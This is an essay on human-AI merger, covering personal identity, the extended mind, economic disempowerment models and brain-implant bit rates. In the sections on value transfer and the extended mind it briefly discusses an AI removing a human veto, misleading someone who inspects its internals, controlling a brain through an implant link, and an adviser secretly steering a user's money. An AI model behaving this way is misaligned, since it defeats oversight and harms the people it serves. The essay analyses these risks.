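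One weakness of the argument is that it is hard to test. By stipulation, the new parts produce the same behaviour as the old, so the patient would say "I feel fine" whether or not she felt anything. Chalmers knows this, and his case rests on how strange it would be for someone to be so wrong about her own experience. That strangeness is some evidence, but people with certain kinds of brain damage do deny that they are blind or paralysed.

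*Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) describes Schneider's proposed "chip test". Surgeons would put chips in areas of the brain responsible for consciousness, and researchers would ask patients whether any of their experience had gone missing. If patients reported losses, the chips would be made of the wrong material to support consciousness. But the test could not settle Chalmers's case, because patients whose chips perfectly copied the old tissue would give the same reports whether or not any experience had been lost.

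If consciousness continues, the next question is whether the same person continues. Chalmers supposes that a man, Dave, has 1% of his brain replaced with artificial parts each month. It is natural to think that Dave survives the first month, and that whoever exists after any month survives the next. If so, Dave still exists at month 100, when his brain is wholly artificial. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say that one of the replacements killed him. If each step replaced only one neuron, they would have to say that replacing a single neuron can kill a person.

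Arguments of this form can go wrong. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, but removing enough of them does. Perhaps Dave survives a little less each month, and by the end has mostly died. Chalmers replies that the matter in everyone's brain gets replaced over the years, so anyone who thinks gradual replacement slowly kills Dave should wonder whether this natural replacement is slowly killing them too.

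### One brain, replaced by tenths and then copied

In a thought experiment, a surgeon replaces a tenth of a woman's brain each month with silicon that does the same work. After ten months, the woman, Ruth, has a brain made entirely of silicon, but the rest of her body is unchanged. In the eleventh month, a technician records the state of her silicon brain and builds a duplicate, which wakes up in a robot body in the next room and asks for Ruth's husband.

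On the **psychological continuity** account, a person persists if the right causal chain connects her later memories, beliefs and character with her earlier ones. Ruth meets this condition after ten months, but the robot seems to meet it too, because it remembers her wedding as clearly as she does. They cannot both be Ruth, because one can be injured while the other is unharmed.

Some philosophers respond that a person survives as whoever continues her most closely. The woman with the human body would then be Ruth. But if the technician had destroyed her brain while recording it, the robot would be Ruth, even though the robot itself would be no different. Others hold that the mind must keep running on the same continuing hardware. This view, which Weber considers arguably the standard view of personal identity in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, rules out the robot in both cases.

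**Bodily continuity.** Animalists hold that each of us is a human organism and lasts as long as that organism lives. Weber notes that on the usual version of this view, the organism can outlive its brain, so Ruth can survive the whole replacement as long as her body stays alive. She would survive even if the new silicon wiped out all her memories, though many people would find little comfort in that. The robot cannot be Ruth, even if it misses her husband, because it is not an organism. If doctors later removed the silicon brain from her body and let the body die, Ruth would die too.

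Derek Parfit thought that philosophers should worry about psychological connection rather than identity. He considered a case in which surgeons separate the two halves of a patient's brain and put them in different bodies, so that two people wake up with an equal claim to be the patient. They can't both be her, and since their claims are equal, neither is. But Parfit saw no reason for her to think this as bad as death, because each has the psychological connection to her that makes ordinary survival worth wanting. If he was right, Ruth should care about that connection, and she has it with both the woman and the robot.

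Parfit's view makes the copying less frightening, but it leaves open who owns the house and who is married to Ruth's husband. The robot has Ruth's memories of buying the house and marrying him, but as Chalmers points out, most people would still say that the possessions and friends belong to the one with the original body.

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone remain the same person. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity and 17% a biological one. In the same survey, 38% leaned towards the view that a person survives a teletransporter that rebuilds her from new matter, and 31% leaned towards the view that she dies. The survey had no question about uploading.

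### Why the speed of replacement might matter

Keith Wiley and Randal Koene argue that the speed of brain replacement makes no difference to whether a person survives it. If Ruth survives ten months of surgery, it is not obvious why she would die if the surgeon did it all in a second. Wiley and Koene estimate that replacing a brain at a thousand neurons per second would take about a thousand days, and they see no speed between that and instant replacement at which survival could plausibly stop. They conclude that a person survives either both gradual replacement and copying or neither.

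Weber thinks this is wrong about ordinary objects. A car remains the same car if a garage replaces one worn part each year, but not if the garage scraps every part overnight and assembles the same model from new ones. He explains the difference by whether an object's earlier state causes its later state from within. When replacement is slow, each new part has time to join the working whole before the next arrives.

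He illustrates this with a simple model. An object has 100 equal parts, and a new part needs three units of time to become established. If a mechanic replaces *r* parts in each unit, then after the first three units there are always 3*r* parts that are too new to count, so the number of established parts is

100 − 3*r*.

Replacing one part at a time leaves 97 parts established, replacing five leaves 85, and replacing ten leaves 70. If silicon took three months to settle in, about 70% of Ruth's brain would be established even at the lowest point. A surgeon who replaced a third of her brain each month would leave none of it established by the end of the third month.

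The model shows how speed could matter, but the three units are an assumption. Nobody knows how long a silicon neuron would take to become part of Ruth, or what percentage she would need. Weber accepts that there may be no sharp line between survival and death for people, cars or trees, though he admits that this is much harder to accept about oneself.

### Schneider's argument that merging could end the person

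The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks people who merge with machines may kill themselves without realising it. In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), she argues against the belief that a person is a pattern of information. Ray Kurzweil holds a version of this belief. He compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which lasts although the water changes constantly.

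Schneider's counterexample comes from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to move his mind into an android. After the scan, he is still in his own body and still has the tumour. The android has his pattern, but that doesn't help him. Schneider concludes that having the same pattern is not enough to be the same person, and that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time. Under that condition, no scan can make Jake immortal.

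This is a strong argument against copying, but it does not show that gradual merging is fatal, because Ruth never jumps anywhere during her ten months of surgery. Schneider gives two other reasons to think that merging could kill Ruth. Chips might not support consciousness, in which case replacing the wrong areas would leave a body that behaves like Ruth but feels nothing. Or the enhancements might change her memories and personality so much that they break her psychological continuity.

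Turner and Schneider imagine a shop in 2045 that sells a package called "Merge", which augments a customer's mental functions and transfers them all to the cloud over five years. If a person is essentially her brain, buying the package kills her. If she is a soul, her survival depends on whether her soul is transferred too. They also reject the popular comparison between a mind and a program, because a program is an abstract list of instructions, like an equation, whereas minds exist in time and cause things to happen. A defender of uploading can answer that a person is a program being run, which happens in time. But two computers can run the same program, so this answer doesn't settle which of them, if either, would be the original person.

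They recommend "metaphysical humility". Since nobody knows which theory of identity is correct, people should be wary of any enhancement that might be fatal under a respectable one. They want regulators to make companies disclose the dispute about identity, as drug companies must disclose medical risks. For now, they also advise people to prefer biological enhancements to chips that replace brain tissue. Schneider has sometimes gone further, writing in a Financial Times article quoted in Futurism's *Scientist* that someone who keeps adding chips should expect that "there will be a point at which you end your life". Her own arguments don't support that certainty, because on some of the theories she takes seriously there is no such point.

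Chalmers shares this uncertainty but is more hopeful. He would hesitate before a procedure that destroyed his brain and built a copy, but he is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival, and he would happily choose it over an increasingly slow biological life.

However, Chalmers's main argument depends on each new part doing exactly what the old one did, and someone who merges to keep up with superintelligence wants parts that do more. He discusses this case only briefly. He thinks a person would survive even a complete change in how her mind works, if it happened one component at a time and each stage had reasonable psychological continuity with the last. But small steps can add up, as they do in value drift. Ruth at stage 500 might remember stage 499 perfectly but have no memory of her wedding and no interest in her husband. Whether she would still be Ruth is much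 less clear than it was when the silicon only copied her neurons.

### When a tool becomes part of a mind

Some people think that merging needs no surgery, because a mind can already include things outside the head. Clark and Chalmers made the best-known case that minds can extend this way in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and consults a notebook of useful information as other people consult their memories. They argue that what is written there can be among Otto's beliefs. The philosopher Gertler considers this more contentious than their claim that a calculator someone always carries and uses may be part of how she thinks.

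Erler and Müller list three conditions that Clark later gave for a resource such as a notebook or phone to qualify. The resource must be reliably available, and the person must typically use it. She must accept what it provides more or less automatically. She must also be able to get at the information easily when she needs it.

Erler and Müller apply these conditions to a man called Theodore, whose phone carries an AI adviser on moral questions. He takes it everywhere and always follows its advice without hesitation. If the extended mind thesis is true, one could say that Theodore himself is reasoning when the adviser reasons, but they note that the thesis is controversial.

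If the adviser is an AI agent with a goal of its own, such as directing money into its maker's investment funds, it still meets all three conditions. The less Theodore checks, the better it meets the second. But a nephew whom a widow trusts to manage her bank account could meet them too, and nobody would call him part of her mind, especially if he stole her money. The conditions do not mention goals because Clark and Chalmers were thinking of notebooks, which have none. Otto also wrote his own entries, while Theodore has never examined most of his agent's conclusions.

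To count as part of a user's mind, an agent also seems to need goals that depend on the user's. If Theodore changed his mind about what he wanted, the agent would have to change course. An agent that kept buying the same funds after he had decided to give his money away would be a separate party, however close their relationship. Even if it did count as part of his mind, his mind would then be partly working against him, and that would not keep him in charge.

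The adviser is a tool under Erler and Müller's distinction between enhancements and tools. It gives Theodore "intellectual augmentation", their broader term for any technological improvement in someone's decisions or mental performance. He makes better decisions with it, but if his phone breaks he reasons no better than he did before, and possibly worse from lack of practice. An adviser that questioned him until he worked out the answer himself might leave him a better reasoner even after he switched it off, so there would be a stronger case for calling it an enhancement. The distinction becomes less clear if the extended mind thesis is right, because improving the device would then count as improving Theodore.

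Devices could also affect whether someone remains the same person. Turner and Schneider discuss lifelogs, such as those made with a small camera worn around the neck that takes pictures all day. Software then arranges the pictures into a story. If memory makes someone the same person over time, a lifelog could help by preserving what she would otherwise forget. But some philosophers hold that a person also needs to construct her own life story. If software writes the story, she may have more memories but less of a self, though Turner and Schneider leave open whether it matters who writes it.

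### When humanity and its members have different fates

Suppose everyone in a country walks into a scanner that destroys the brain and builds a copy. If animalists are right that people are biological organisms, the scan kills the whole population. The copies go home with the language, politics and affections of the originals. The country then has no humans in the biological sense, but if humanity is a culture or a set of values, it has lost almost nothing.

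In a neighbouring country, everyone enhances themselves gradually over three hundred years. If Chalmers is right, everyone may survive, because each stage continues the one before. But by the end they may no longer want friends, grieve for anyone or see the point of music, and machines may do almost all of their thinking. Being human would have been a stage of their lives, like childhood. Agar would say that even if they had all survived, they had lost what made their lives worth living as humans.

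Asking the copies and the gradually enhanced people would not settle whether they had remained themselves. The copies would remember walking into the scanner and walking out again. The gradually enhanced people would say that they had never felt better, and that they could not imagine why they used to enjoy things that no longer interested them.

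## Whether merged humans could keep influence beside superintelligent systems

A woman who merged with a machine might remain human and remain herself, yet have no say in anything important. Defenders of the keep-up argument think merging would protect her influence. Neither hybrids nor superintelligence exist yet, so both sides rely on strategic reasoning and models simple enough to work through by hand.

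### Three cases for merging

Some people want humans to merge with machines so that they can match AI systems in ability. In the Axios article *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, Musk says that when humans became much smarter than other primates, those primates ended up in small patches of jungle or in cages and zoos. He calls this one possible outcome for humans.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, made a similar case in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He argued people using tools with their hands could not compete with a mind that thinks a thousand times faster. In a later interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he said that even a superintelligence that killed nobody and served no dictator would leave people as pets, with no say in the future of the universe. If some superintelligence is going to run the world anyway, he would like it to be human. He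 would start with brain-computer interfaces and perhaps end with uploading, though he admitted he could be totally wrong about the route.

A faster brain-computer link might also help people supervise AI systems. According to Fortune (2024), Musk said that an AI able to communicate at terabits per second would get "bored" waiting for people who manage a few bits per second, and compared it to "talking to a tree". But speed matters less than whether the AI cares what people want. People look after trees that cannot communicate at all, and faster communication would not protect a tree from a developer who wanted the land.

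Musk's own figures also suggest that bandwidth is seldom the problem. *Human–AI symbiosis*, a page on the unofficial Musk Wiki, quotes him as saying that a person averages less than one bit per second over a day. If people can send a few bits per second but average less than one, they leave most of the channel unused, because they are asleep, listening or thinking. In the *Elon Musk* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he guessed that implants might reach a megabit per second in about five years. A user would need to form a million bits' worth of intentions every second to fill that channel.

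Altman gave a different reason for merging in his 2017 post. He thought two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, since only one can. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because it would put everyone on one team. Strad, a new graduate writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, hopes that merging would tie an AI's motives to ours more strongly than programming could. The AI part of a hybrid would then have no interests of its own, just as a person's left hand has none.

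Sharing a body does not guarantee shared interests, however. Cancer cells usually die with their host, yet they multiply at its expense. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), by the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey, describes tumours in dogs and Tasmanian devils whose cells outlive their host by spreading to other animals. AI software could leave a human-AI hybrid even more easily, because a copy can run on another computer. The human, who has only one brain, would depend on an AI that did not have to depend on her.

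### How a merger would pass on human values

The argument from shared fate needs an explanation of how a person's values would get into the machine. The pseudonymous writer niplav, who claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment, looked for a clear public explanation of how merging would make AI safer and could not find one. niplav's *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* works through several ways it might.

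In the simplest version, the AI shows a person a range of outcomes, the interface reads how much she likes each one, and the AI aims for the ones she likes most. This assumes that her brain contains a separate record of what she ultimately wants. niplav doubts that it does, because the brain doesn't seem to keep final goals separate from habits and from things people want only as a means to something else. For example, an AI that relied on a smoker's pleasure at the thought of a cigarette would buy him cigarettes even if he wanted to quit.

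Engineers could instead find the parts of an AI most likely to go wrong and have a human brain do the work of those parts. For example, a person might make the long-term plans while the machine handles everything that takes less than a day. Her values would shape the decisions that matter most. But a superintelligence would presumably plan much better than she does. The hybrid would therefore give up much of its advantage for safety, which a rival might not do.

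A third possibility is to let the human override the AI's decisions. If the AI has different goals, niplav points out, it would have a strong reason to remove this veto, because the human could use it to block those goals. The same reasoning applies to any merger with an AI whose goals differ from the human's. If the AI already has the right goals, people have solved the alignment problem without merging.

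Musk argues, as the blogger Tim Urban reported in 2017, that the AI would be an extra layer of the mind and would not feel like a separate party. When someone's cortex drives her to work and her limbic system, which is involved in hunger and emotion, drives her to put it off, she experiences this as one self struggling for discipline. In Musk's view, an argument with her AI would feel the same. niplav objects that the limbic system is not a planner with its own goals and greater intelligence than the cortex. The feeling of unity is also poor evidence of shared goals. If an AI's suggestions felt like her own ideas, she would have more trouble noticing when they served somebody else.

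A two-way link also creates the danger that an AI might take control of a person by sending signals into her brain. A read-only link prevents this, but niplav suggests that an AI that knew someone was inspecting its internal workings could still arrange them to mislead her.

The strongest argument that merging would help oversight is that a person with a fast link might follow an AI's reasoning as it happens and catch it hiding something. niplav accepts this but describes the benefit as a constant factor. If an interface makes a supervisor twice as fast, the advantage disappears once the AI also becomes twice as fast. The supervisor could also do the same work with a keyboard, only more slowly. niplav's argument assumes that AI systems are maximisers, which pursue a goal as far as they can, and an AI with more modest aims might tolerate a human veto. Even so, merging would at best make supervision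 faster, and someone would still have to find a method of supervision that works.

### The human part as a bottleneck

In another objection, Wiblin told Buterin that he expected the brain, which did not evolve to connect to machines, to hold back a rapidly improving AI. He compared the brain to a bird. Someone who wanted to cross from New York to London as fast as possible would not build a plane around a live bird and give the bird some of the work, because it would only slow the plane down.

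A short formula gives a sense of how much. Let *h* be the share of a job that needs the human, measured by how long an unaided person would take over it. Let *b* be the number of times faster she does her share after merging, and *a* the number of times faster the machine does the rest. Then

speed-up = 1 / (*h*/*b* + (1 − *h*)/*a*).

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a whole program runs when only part of it is sped up.

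Suppose a legal case would take an unaided lawyer 1,000 hours, and 5% of the work needs her own judgement. If she merges with a machine that works a thousand times faster than she does, it does the other 950 hours of work in 57 minutes, but her share still takes 50 hours. Together they finish in about 51 hours, roughly 20 times faster than she could alone. If merging also triples the speed of her own thinking, her share takes just under 17 hours, and the speedup rises to about 57 times. An AI that doesn't need her judgement finishes the case in one hour.

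| Human share of the work | Human's own speed-up | Overall speed-up (machine 1,000 times faster) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | about 20 |
| 5% | 3 | about 57 |
| 1% | 1 | about 91 |
| 0.1% | 1 | about 500 |
| none | – | 1,000 |

A better machine would hardly help, because even with an infinitely fast one, the hybrid with an unimproved brain could be at most 20 times faster than the lawyer alone. Cutting her share of the work from 5% to 1% would speed up the hybrid more than tripling her own speed would, so a law firm in a hurry has more reason to take work away from her than to buy her a better implant. Altman wrote in a May 2026 post, quoted in The Nation, that OpenAI wants to build tools to augment people, "not entities to replace them". But augmentation can turn into replacement as *h*, the human share of the work, falls.

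The formula assumes that the lawyer and the machine take turns, but letting them work at the same time would save less than an hour. It also assumes that they understand each other instantly. niplav expects AI systems to think in increasingly alien abstractions, and having to translate these into human concepts would make the hybrid slower than the table suggests.

The most important assumption, which Buterin questioned, is that an AI could do the lawyer's 5% as well as she can. He said that flight is easy to specify, but success in the human world often depends on politics, signalling and seeing through deception, which people have evolved to be good at. He added that AI is already like an aeroplane built around a bird, because engineers train it on terabytes of text and video that people made.

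This is a fair point about AI systems that still handle people badly, but a superintelligence would presumably be better at office politics too. Training on human writing uses work people have already done, and a system can learn a great deal from that work without having people as part of it. Buterin granted that even if people have something to contribute in the short term, competition might later remove them.

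A better reply is that law or trust may require a human to do part of the work even when a machine could do it. A country could require a human judge for every prison sentence, or patients could refuse any operation that a human surgeon had not approved. No rival could then legally finish in an hour by leaving out the human, and a hybrid who thinks three times faster would have an advantage over an ordinary professional with an AI assistant.

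In that case, the rule preserves people's influence, and would do so even if they didn't merge. The rule has to protect the human's judgement as well as her presence. A judge with forty seconds for each case will mostly sign what the machine has written, so she contributes almost nothing to the rulings issued in her name.

A slow hybrid could still be in charge if her 5% set the goals, just as the owner of a shipping line directs the business without steering the ships. But this works only if the machine reliably does what she wants, and in that case she could also direct it by email, without merging with it.

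### Competition between hybrids and AI-run firms

Even if hybrids worked well, they could lose ground to rivals that grow faster. Suppose that hybrids start with 90% of the world's resources and increase them by 10% a year. Firms run entirely by AI start with the other 10% and grow by 30% a year. The two shares are equal when

0.9 × 1.10^*t* = 0.1 × 1.30^*t*,

which gives *t* = ln 9 / ln(1.30/1.10), or about 13 years. After thirty years the hybrids are about 17 times richer than when they started, but they own less than 6% of everything.

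These growth rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on the gap between them. If the AI-run firms grew by 12% a year instead of 30%, they would need about 122 years to catch up. The model also leaves out taxes, laws, war and ownership. If hybrids owned all the shares in the AI-run firms, they would own the profits, but AI would still make the firms' decisions.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions about investments and supplies, so companies that keep strict human oversight will lose out to companies that don't. In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy or even get wealthier while their share of economic influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to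 meet their basic needs.

The argument is that institutions serve people because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, so neither can ignore people for long. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to listen to its citizens. Rich AI companies could also use their money to influence politics and culture, which would make the change harder to reverse.

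Kulveit and colleagues write about humans in general, but their reasoning also seems to apply within a hybrid. An employer has a reason to keep a hybrid's brain involved as long as it contributes something useful, but once it contributes nothing, it is an expense. Buterin said that in a competitive world, the winner is whoever is "willing to just give up their creativity" and leave every decision to the machines. He meant this as a reason to merge, but by the same logic, a hybrid who let her machine part decide everything would beat one who insisted on thinking for herself.

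Hendrycks (2023) makes the evolutionary version of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argues that natural selection acts on any systems that vary and compete, and that selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards others. An AI can be selfish in this sense without bad intentions. For example, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) counts an AI as selfish if it helps people develop more intelligent AIs that they understand less well, because this reduces human control. Investors could select hybrids in the same way by funding whichever designs earned most.

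Bostrom's 2004 paper "The Future of Human Evolution" described possible futures in which competition keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being that people care about. Buterin, drawing on Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, raised a similar fear about uploads. He feared that uploads that copied themselves would crowd out the rest until nobody could have any leisure, and that competition might then favour less and less conscious minds. He said his first instinct in such a world might be to board a spacecraft and leave at 99% of the speed of light.

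People sometimes restrain competition, as most countries do by banning child labour even though it is cheap. Bostrom thought that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent the futures he described, because any group that held back alone would lose to the others. In the model, the hybrids would have about 13 years to agree on such a policy while they were the majority owners. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people might not see the need, since growth and apparent prosperity would hide the shift in power. They also write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping that shift.

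*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption. If something interrupted that progress, the gap in growth rates might never open.

### Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

Evolution has also turned competitors into partners. The complex cells of plants and animals began when two kinds of microbe joined. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and the ecologist Michael Hochberg proposed in a 2025 article in the journal PNAS that growing dependence between humans and AI might similarly produce an integrated individual, on which natural selection would act as a whole. If that happened, humans and AI would no longer compete as separate species.

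The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix recommends that humans merge with AI. An article carried by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026) quotes him telling the TED conference that merging is "the next major transition". He predicted that a colleague would get a brain chip first and that others would hold out for a while but eventually give in. In the summary of his talk, *Why humans should merge with AI*, he urges people to "eat the AI". Benson (2026), in *Reporting back from TED 2026*, recorded another of his lines: "Mergers that succeed leave descendants. Mergers that fail leave fossils."

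Rainey is more cautious. His 2026 paper sets out the conditions a human and an AI would have to meet to count as one evolutionary individual, and the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* stresses that he does not predict this will happen. The combined units would have to differ from one another, reproduce, and pass on their organisation to their offspring. A woman and her chatbot do not meet these conditions, because her daughter is born without the chatbot.

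He considers three routes:

1. AI systems become permanent infrastructure that shapes which people thrive. They change the course of human evolution, but the combination of human and AI does not reproduce, so it falls short of being an individual.
2. AI systems reproduce and evolve by themselves, then form partnerships with humans. Their interests could diverge, so the partnership would need some way to punish cheating.
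3. Every child receives an AI that carries over what its parents' AIs have learned. Families of humans and AIs would then reproduce together, and Rainey thinks this is the clearest candidate.

The third route needs no new biology. Rainey (2023) argued in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that copying the algorithms from the parents' devices to the child's would be enough. But selection among families takes generations, and in the growth model above, the AI-run firms overtake the hybrids before a child born at the start finishes school.

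Firms could evolve faster. Rainey suggests that a company might store its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI and copy that AI into new branches, which would recruit new people. Markets would then favour the companies that copied themselves most reliably. He thinks those companies would probably select, train or keep people according to how well they complied with the AI's routines. Humans merged with AI in this way would have less influence than most employees have today.

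The history of the cell is also worrying. One of the two microbes gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, and that having created the AI would not protect them. Mitochondria do not control cells, yet they easily pass Phoenix's test because they have left an enormous number of descendants.

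Such an individual would not necessarily be a single mind either. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, argues that a human-AI composite could have some properties of an evolutionary individual but still need further organisation to become a cognitive one. People could therefore belong to a very successful evolutionary unit without being hybrids in the strict sense or understanding what the unit was doing.

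The partnership might turn out better than this. In a statement published by idw, a German science news service, the researchers' institute said the outcome would depend less on technology than on how societies, governments and institutions shape the relationship. That is plausible, but humans would then have to use their influence while they still had it.

### Augmenting people while halting AI

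Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still want people to enhance themselves, but on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer "No" to the question *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*

Yudkowsky and Soares compare augmented humans to cyborg horses. In principle, someone could build a cyborg horse that keeps up with the fastest racing car. But nobody could have built one with 1908 technology to compete with the Model T, even with a twenty-year head start. Building cars was a much easier way to get speed than improving horses, and Yudkowsky and Soares think building computers is similarly an easier way to get intelligence than improving brains.

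They also think people underestimate existing devices. A screen already delivers information from the internet to the brain, and the visual system takes in words well. To do better, an interface would have to present knowledge in whatever form the brain uses for beliefs and skills, and scientists are far from knowing that form. Keyboards and steering wheels are hard to improve on for output. Even if someone could control ten computers by thought, an AI might control a million and work ten thousand times faster.

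The comparison with horses is mainly about which technology arrives first. Wiblin made the same point when he said that dangerous AI might come within five or ten years, before interfaces were ready. His bird example raises a separate difficulty, which would remain even if good interfaces arrived tomorrow. But unlike horses, which had no say in whether people built cars, people can decide whether to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares want them to stop AI research and development and to augment human intelligence. With AI halted, enhanced people would only have to be clever enough to help find a way out of the danger, which is much easier than matching a superintelligence.

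This plan avoids both the bottleneck and the growth race, but it depends entirely on the halt. *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that limiting AI would require government surveillance and coercion on an unprecedented scale, and predicts that people will "roll the dice" instead. Altman wrote in 2017 that the process "probably cannot be stopped", though he ended the same post by calling for worldwide coordination.

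A weaker rule might ban AI systems that operate without humans but allow hybrids. Wiblin thought that even this would be hard to achieve. Buterin suggested that a large brain-interface industry could help, because its investors would have a financial reason to argue that AI separate from humans is the dangerous kind. Regulators would still need to decide how much the human must contribute to a hybrid. Otherwise a company could connect its AI to a worker who approves everything and call the result a hybrid.

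Enhancement also carries risks during a halt. niplav points out that AI developers could use the same interfaces to speed up their own work, and that a few people with superhuman intelligence might be corrupted by their power. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a partial understanding of how brains store knowledge might give AI researchers useful ideas before biologists could finish their work. Better interfaces could therefore hasten the arrival of the AI systems that people hoped to keep up with.

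### Who would be left out

If merging lets people keep up but costs as much as a house, those who can afford it would have influence beside superintelligence, and everyone else would have to live with two more powerful groups instead of one. Musk hopes for the opposite. In remarks quoted by Axios, he said that Neuralink should bring "a sort of democratization of intelligence" and prevent a monopoly. A cheap implant might do that, but the more of a merged person's thinking a machine does, the more that person's power depends on how much computing they can afford. Two people with the same implant would still have unequal power if only one of them could rent a data centre.

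Some people would also refuse to merge whatever the benefits, and they might not mind losing influence. Wiblin said he had enjoyed being a child, when adults he didn't understand kept him safe and let him play, and he could imagine enjoying that again under the care of superintelligent machines. Buterin answered that many people worth tens of millions keep working when they could retire, which suggests that they want to matter. Wiblin thought such people were overrepresented in the news. Both may be right about different people, but the comparison with childhood is imperfect because parents usually love their children, and children expect to grow up.

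Who owns the machinery may matter even more than its price. An accountant might rent the machine parts of her mind from a company. Once those parts hold many of her memories, she can't cancel without losing part of herself, so the company can raise the price whenever it likes. It can also send an update that makes its own products seem slightly more attractive to her. A million customers like her may hold important jobs and vote in every election, but much of their influence would belong to the company.

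*Don't Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull*, in Current Affairs, argues that nobody should trust Musk with this technology. But the problem would remain under a nicer owner, because that owner could sell the company. According to CryptoSlate, Buterin worries that merging could give more power to people who are already powerful, and he wants a security-focused open-source movement to lead the work instead of closed companies and venture capital funds. Open software would let the accountant see what an update does and move her memories to another supplier. She would still need chips, electricity and somewhere to run her machine parts, and in the growth model she would be bidding for them against firms that grow three times as fast as she does.

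## What brain implants and genetic enhancement have achieved so far

Merging with computers can help people keep up with superintelligence only if an interface lets a healthy person do more than she already can with her hands, eyes and voice. Present implants help paralysed people a great deal, but the best of them let a user control a computer only about as well as a healthy person with a mouse. Genetic enhancement is even slower, because choosing among embryos might add a few IQ points, but the child would need about twenty years to grow up.

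### From firing neurons to a cursor or a word

When someone with an implant tries to move her hand, neurons in her motor cortex fire faster or slower, even if a spinal injury stops the command from reaching the hand. Software counts the neurons' electrical pulses many times a second. To calibrate the software, she watches a cursor move and tries to move her hand along with it, while the software estimates how each neuron's firing changes with direction.

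A simple decoder then works out how fast the cursor should move to the right:

speed = *w*₁(*f*₁ − *b*₁) + *w*₂(*f*₂ − *b*₂) + …

Here *f* is a neuron's current firing rate, *b* is its resting rate, and *w* is a weight learned during calibration. Suppose one neuron rests at 10 pulses per second and has a weight of 30, and another rests at 20 and has a weight of −15. If they fire at 16 and 12, the cursor moves right at 30 × 6 + (−15) × (−8) = 300 pixels per second. Real decoders combine hundreds of signals and often use neural networks. The user also watches the cursor and corrects its path as it moves.

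To restore speech, surgeons put the electrodes in brain areas that control the lips, tongue and larynx. The patient tries to talk, and a neural network estimates which sounds he is attempting. *A Lost Voice Regained* describes a system that generated the 100 most likely sentences, used a language model to help rank them, and spoke the top-ranked one in a synthetic copy of the patient's old voice. The software therefore supplies some of the message. If the brain signals fit "a cup of tea" and "a cup of key" equally well, the language model will rank "a cup of tea" higher. This will usually be correct, but the system will also tend to replace unusual sentences with ordinary ones.

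### How to count the bits

A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. In a 2017 trial that *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* describes, researchers highlighted one square at a time on a 6 × 6 grid and asked paralysed participants to select it. They calculated the information transfer rate as

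bits per second = (right selections − wrong selections) × log₂(*N* − 1) / seconds,

where *N* is the number of squares. Each mistake cancels a correct selection, because someone typing would have to go back and delete it. A participant who makes 40 selections in a minute and gets 36 right scores 32 × log₂35 / 60, or about 2.7 bits per second. The three people in the trial reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*.

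Other researchers use a different formula. In *Real-world evaluation of deep learning decoders for motor imagery EEG-based BCIs*, the information in each selection is

log₂*N* + *P* log₂*P* + (1 − *P*) log₂((1 − *P*)/(*N* − 1)),

where *P* is the share of selections that are right. For the same participant, this gives about 2.8 bits per second, so the choice of formula hardly matters. But if she got only 24 of her 40 selections right, she would score 0.7 on the first formula and 1.4 on the second.

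The score also depends on the size of the grid, because a correct click counts for more bits when there are more squares to choose from. Scoring 11 bits per second takes more than two net correct clicks per second on a grid of 36 squares, but only slightly more than one on a grid of 900.

### Neuralink's numbers

Neuralink's performance figures are the company's own. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) compiles the company's announcements and lists 21 participants worldwide as of 28 January 2026. By 25 November the company counted more than 30, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration had also just allowed it to begin a pivotal trial in people with the nerve disease ALS. This permission is not approval of the implant, but a pivotal trial can support an application to sell a device.

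The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that Neuralink published an update on 1 October 2026 covering more than 50,000 hours of recordings, over 9,000 of them from its first participant. Neuralink says that healthy people average 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse and that several participants have reached this range. *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the new cursor record as 11.32 bits per second, which Neuralink claims is faster than most people without a motor impairment can manage.

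At that rate, an hour of perfect, uninterrupted use would transmit

11.32 × 3,600 / 8 ≈ 5,100 bytes,

or about 5 kilobytes. Stored at one byte per character, that is around 850 words of plain text. Seventeen hours of it would come to 87 kilobytes, much less than a typical phone photograph.

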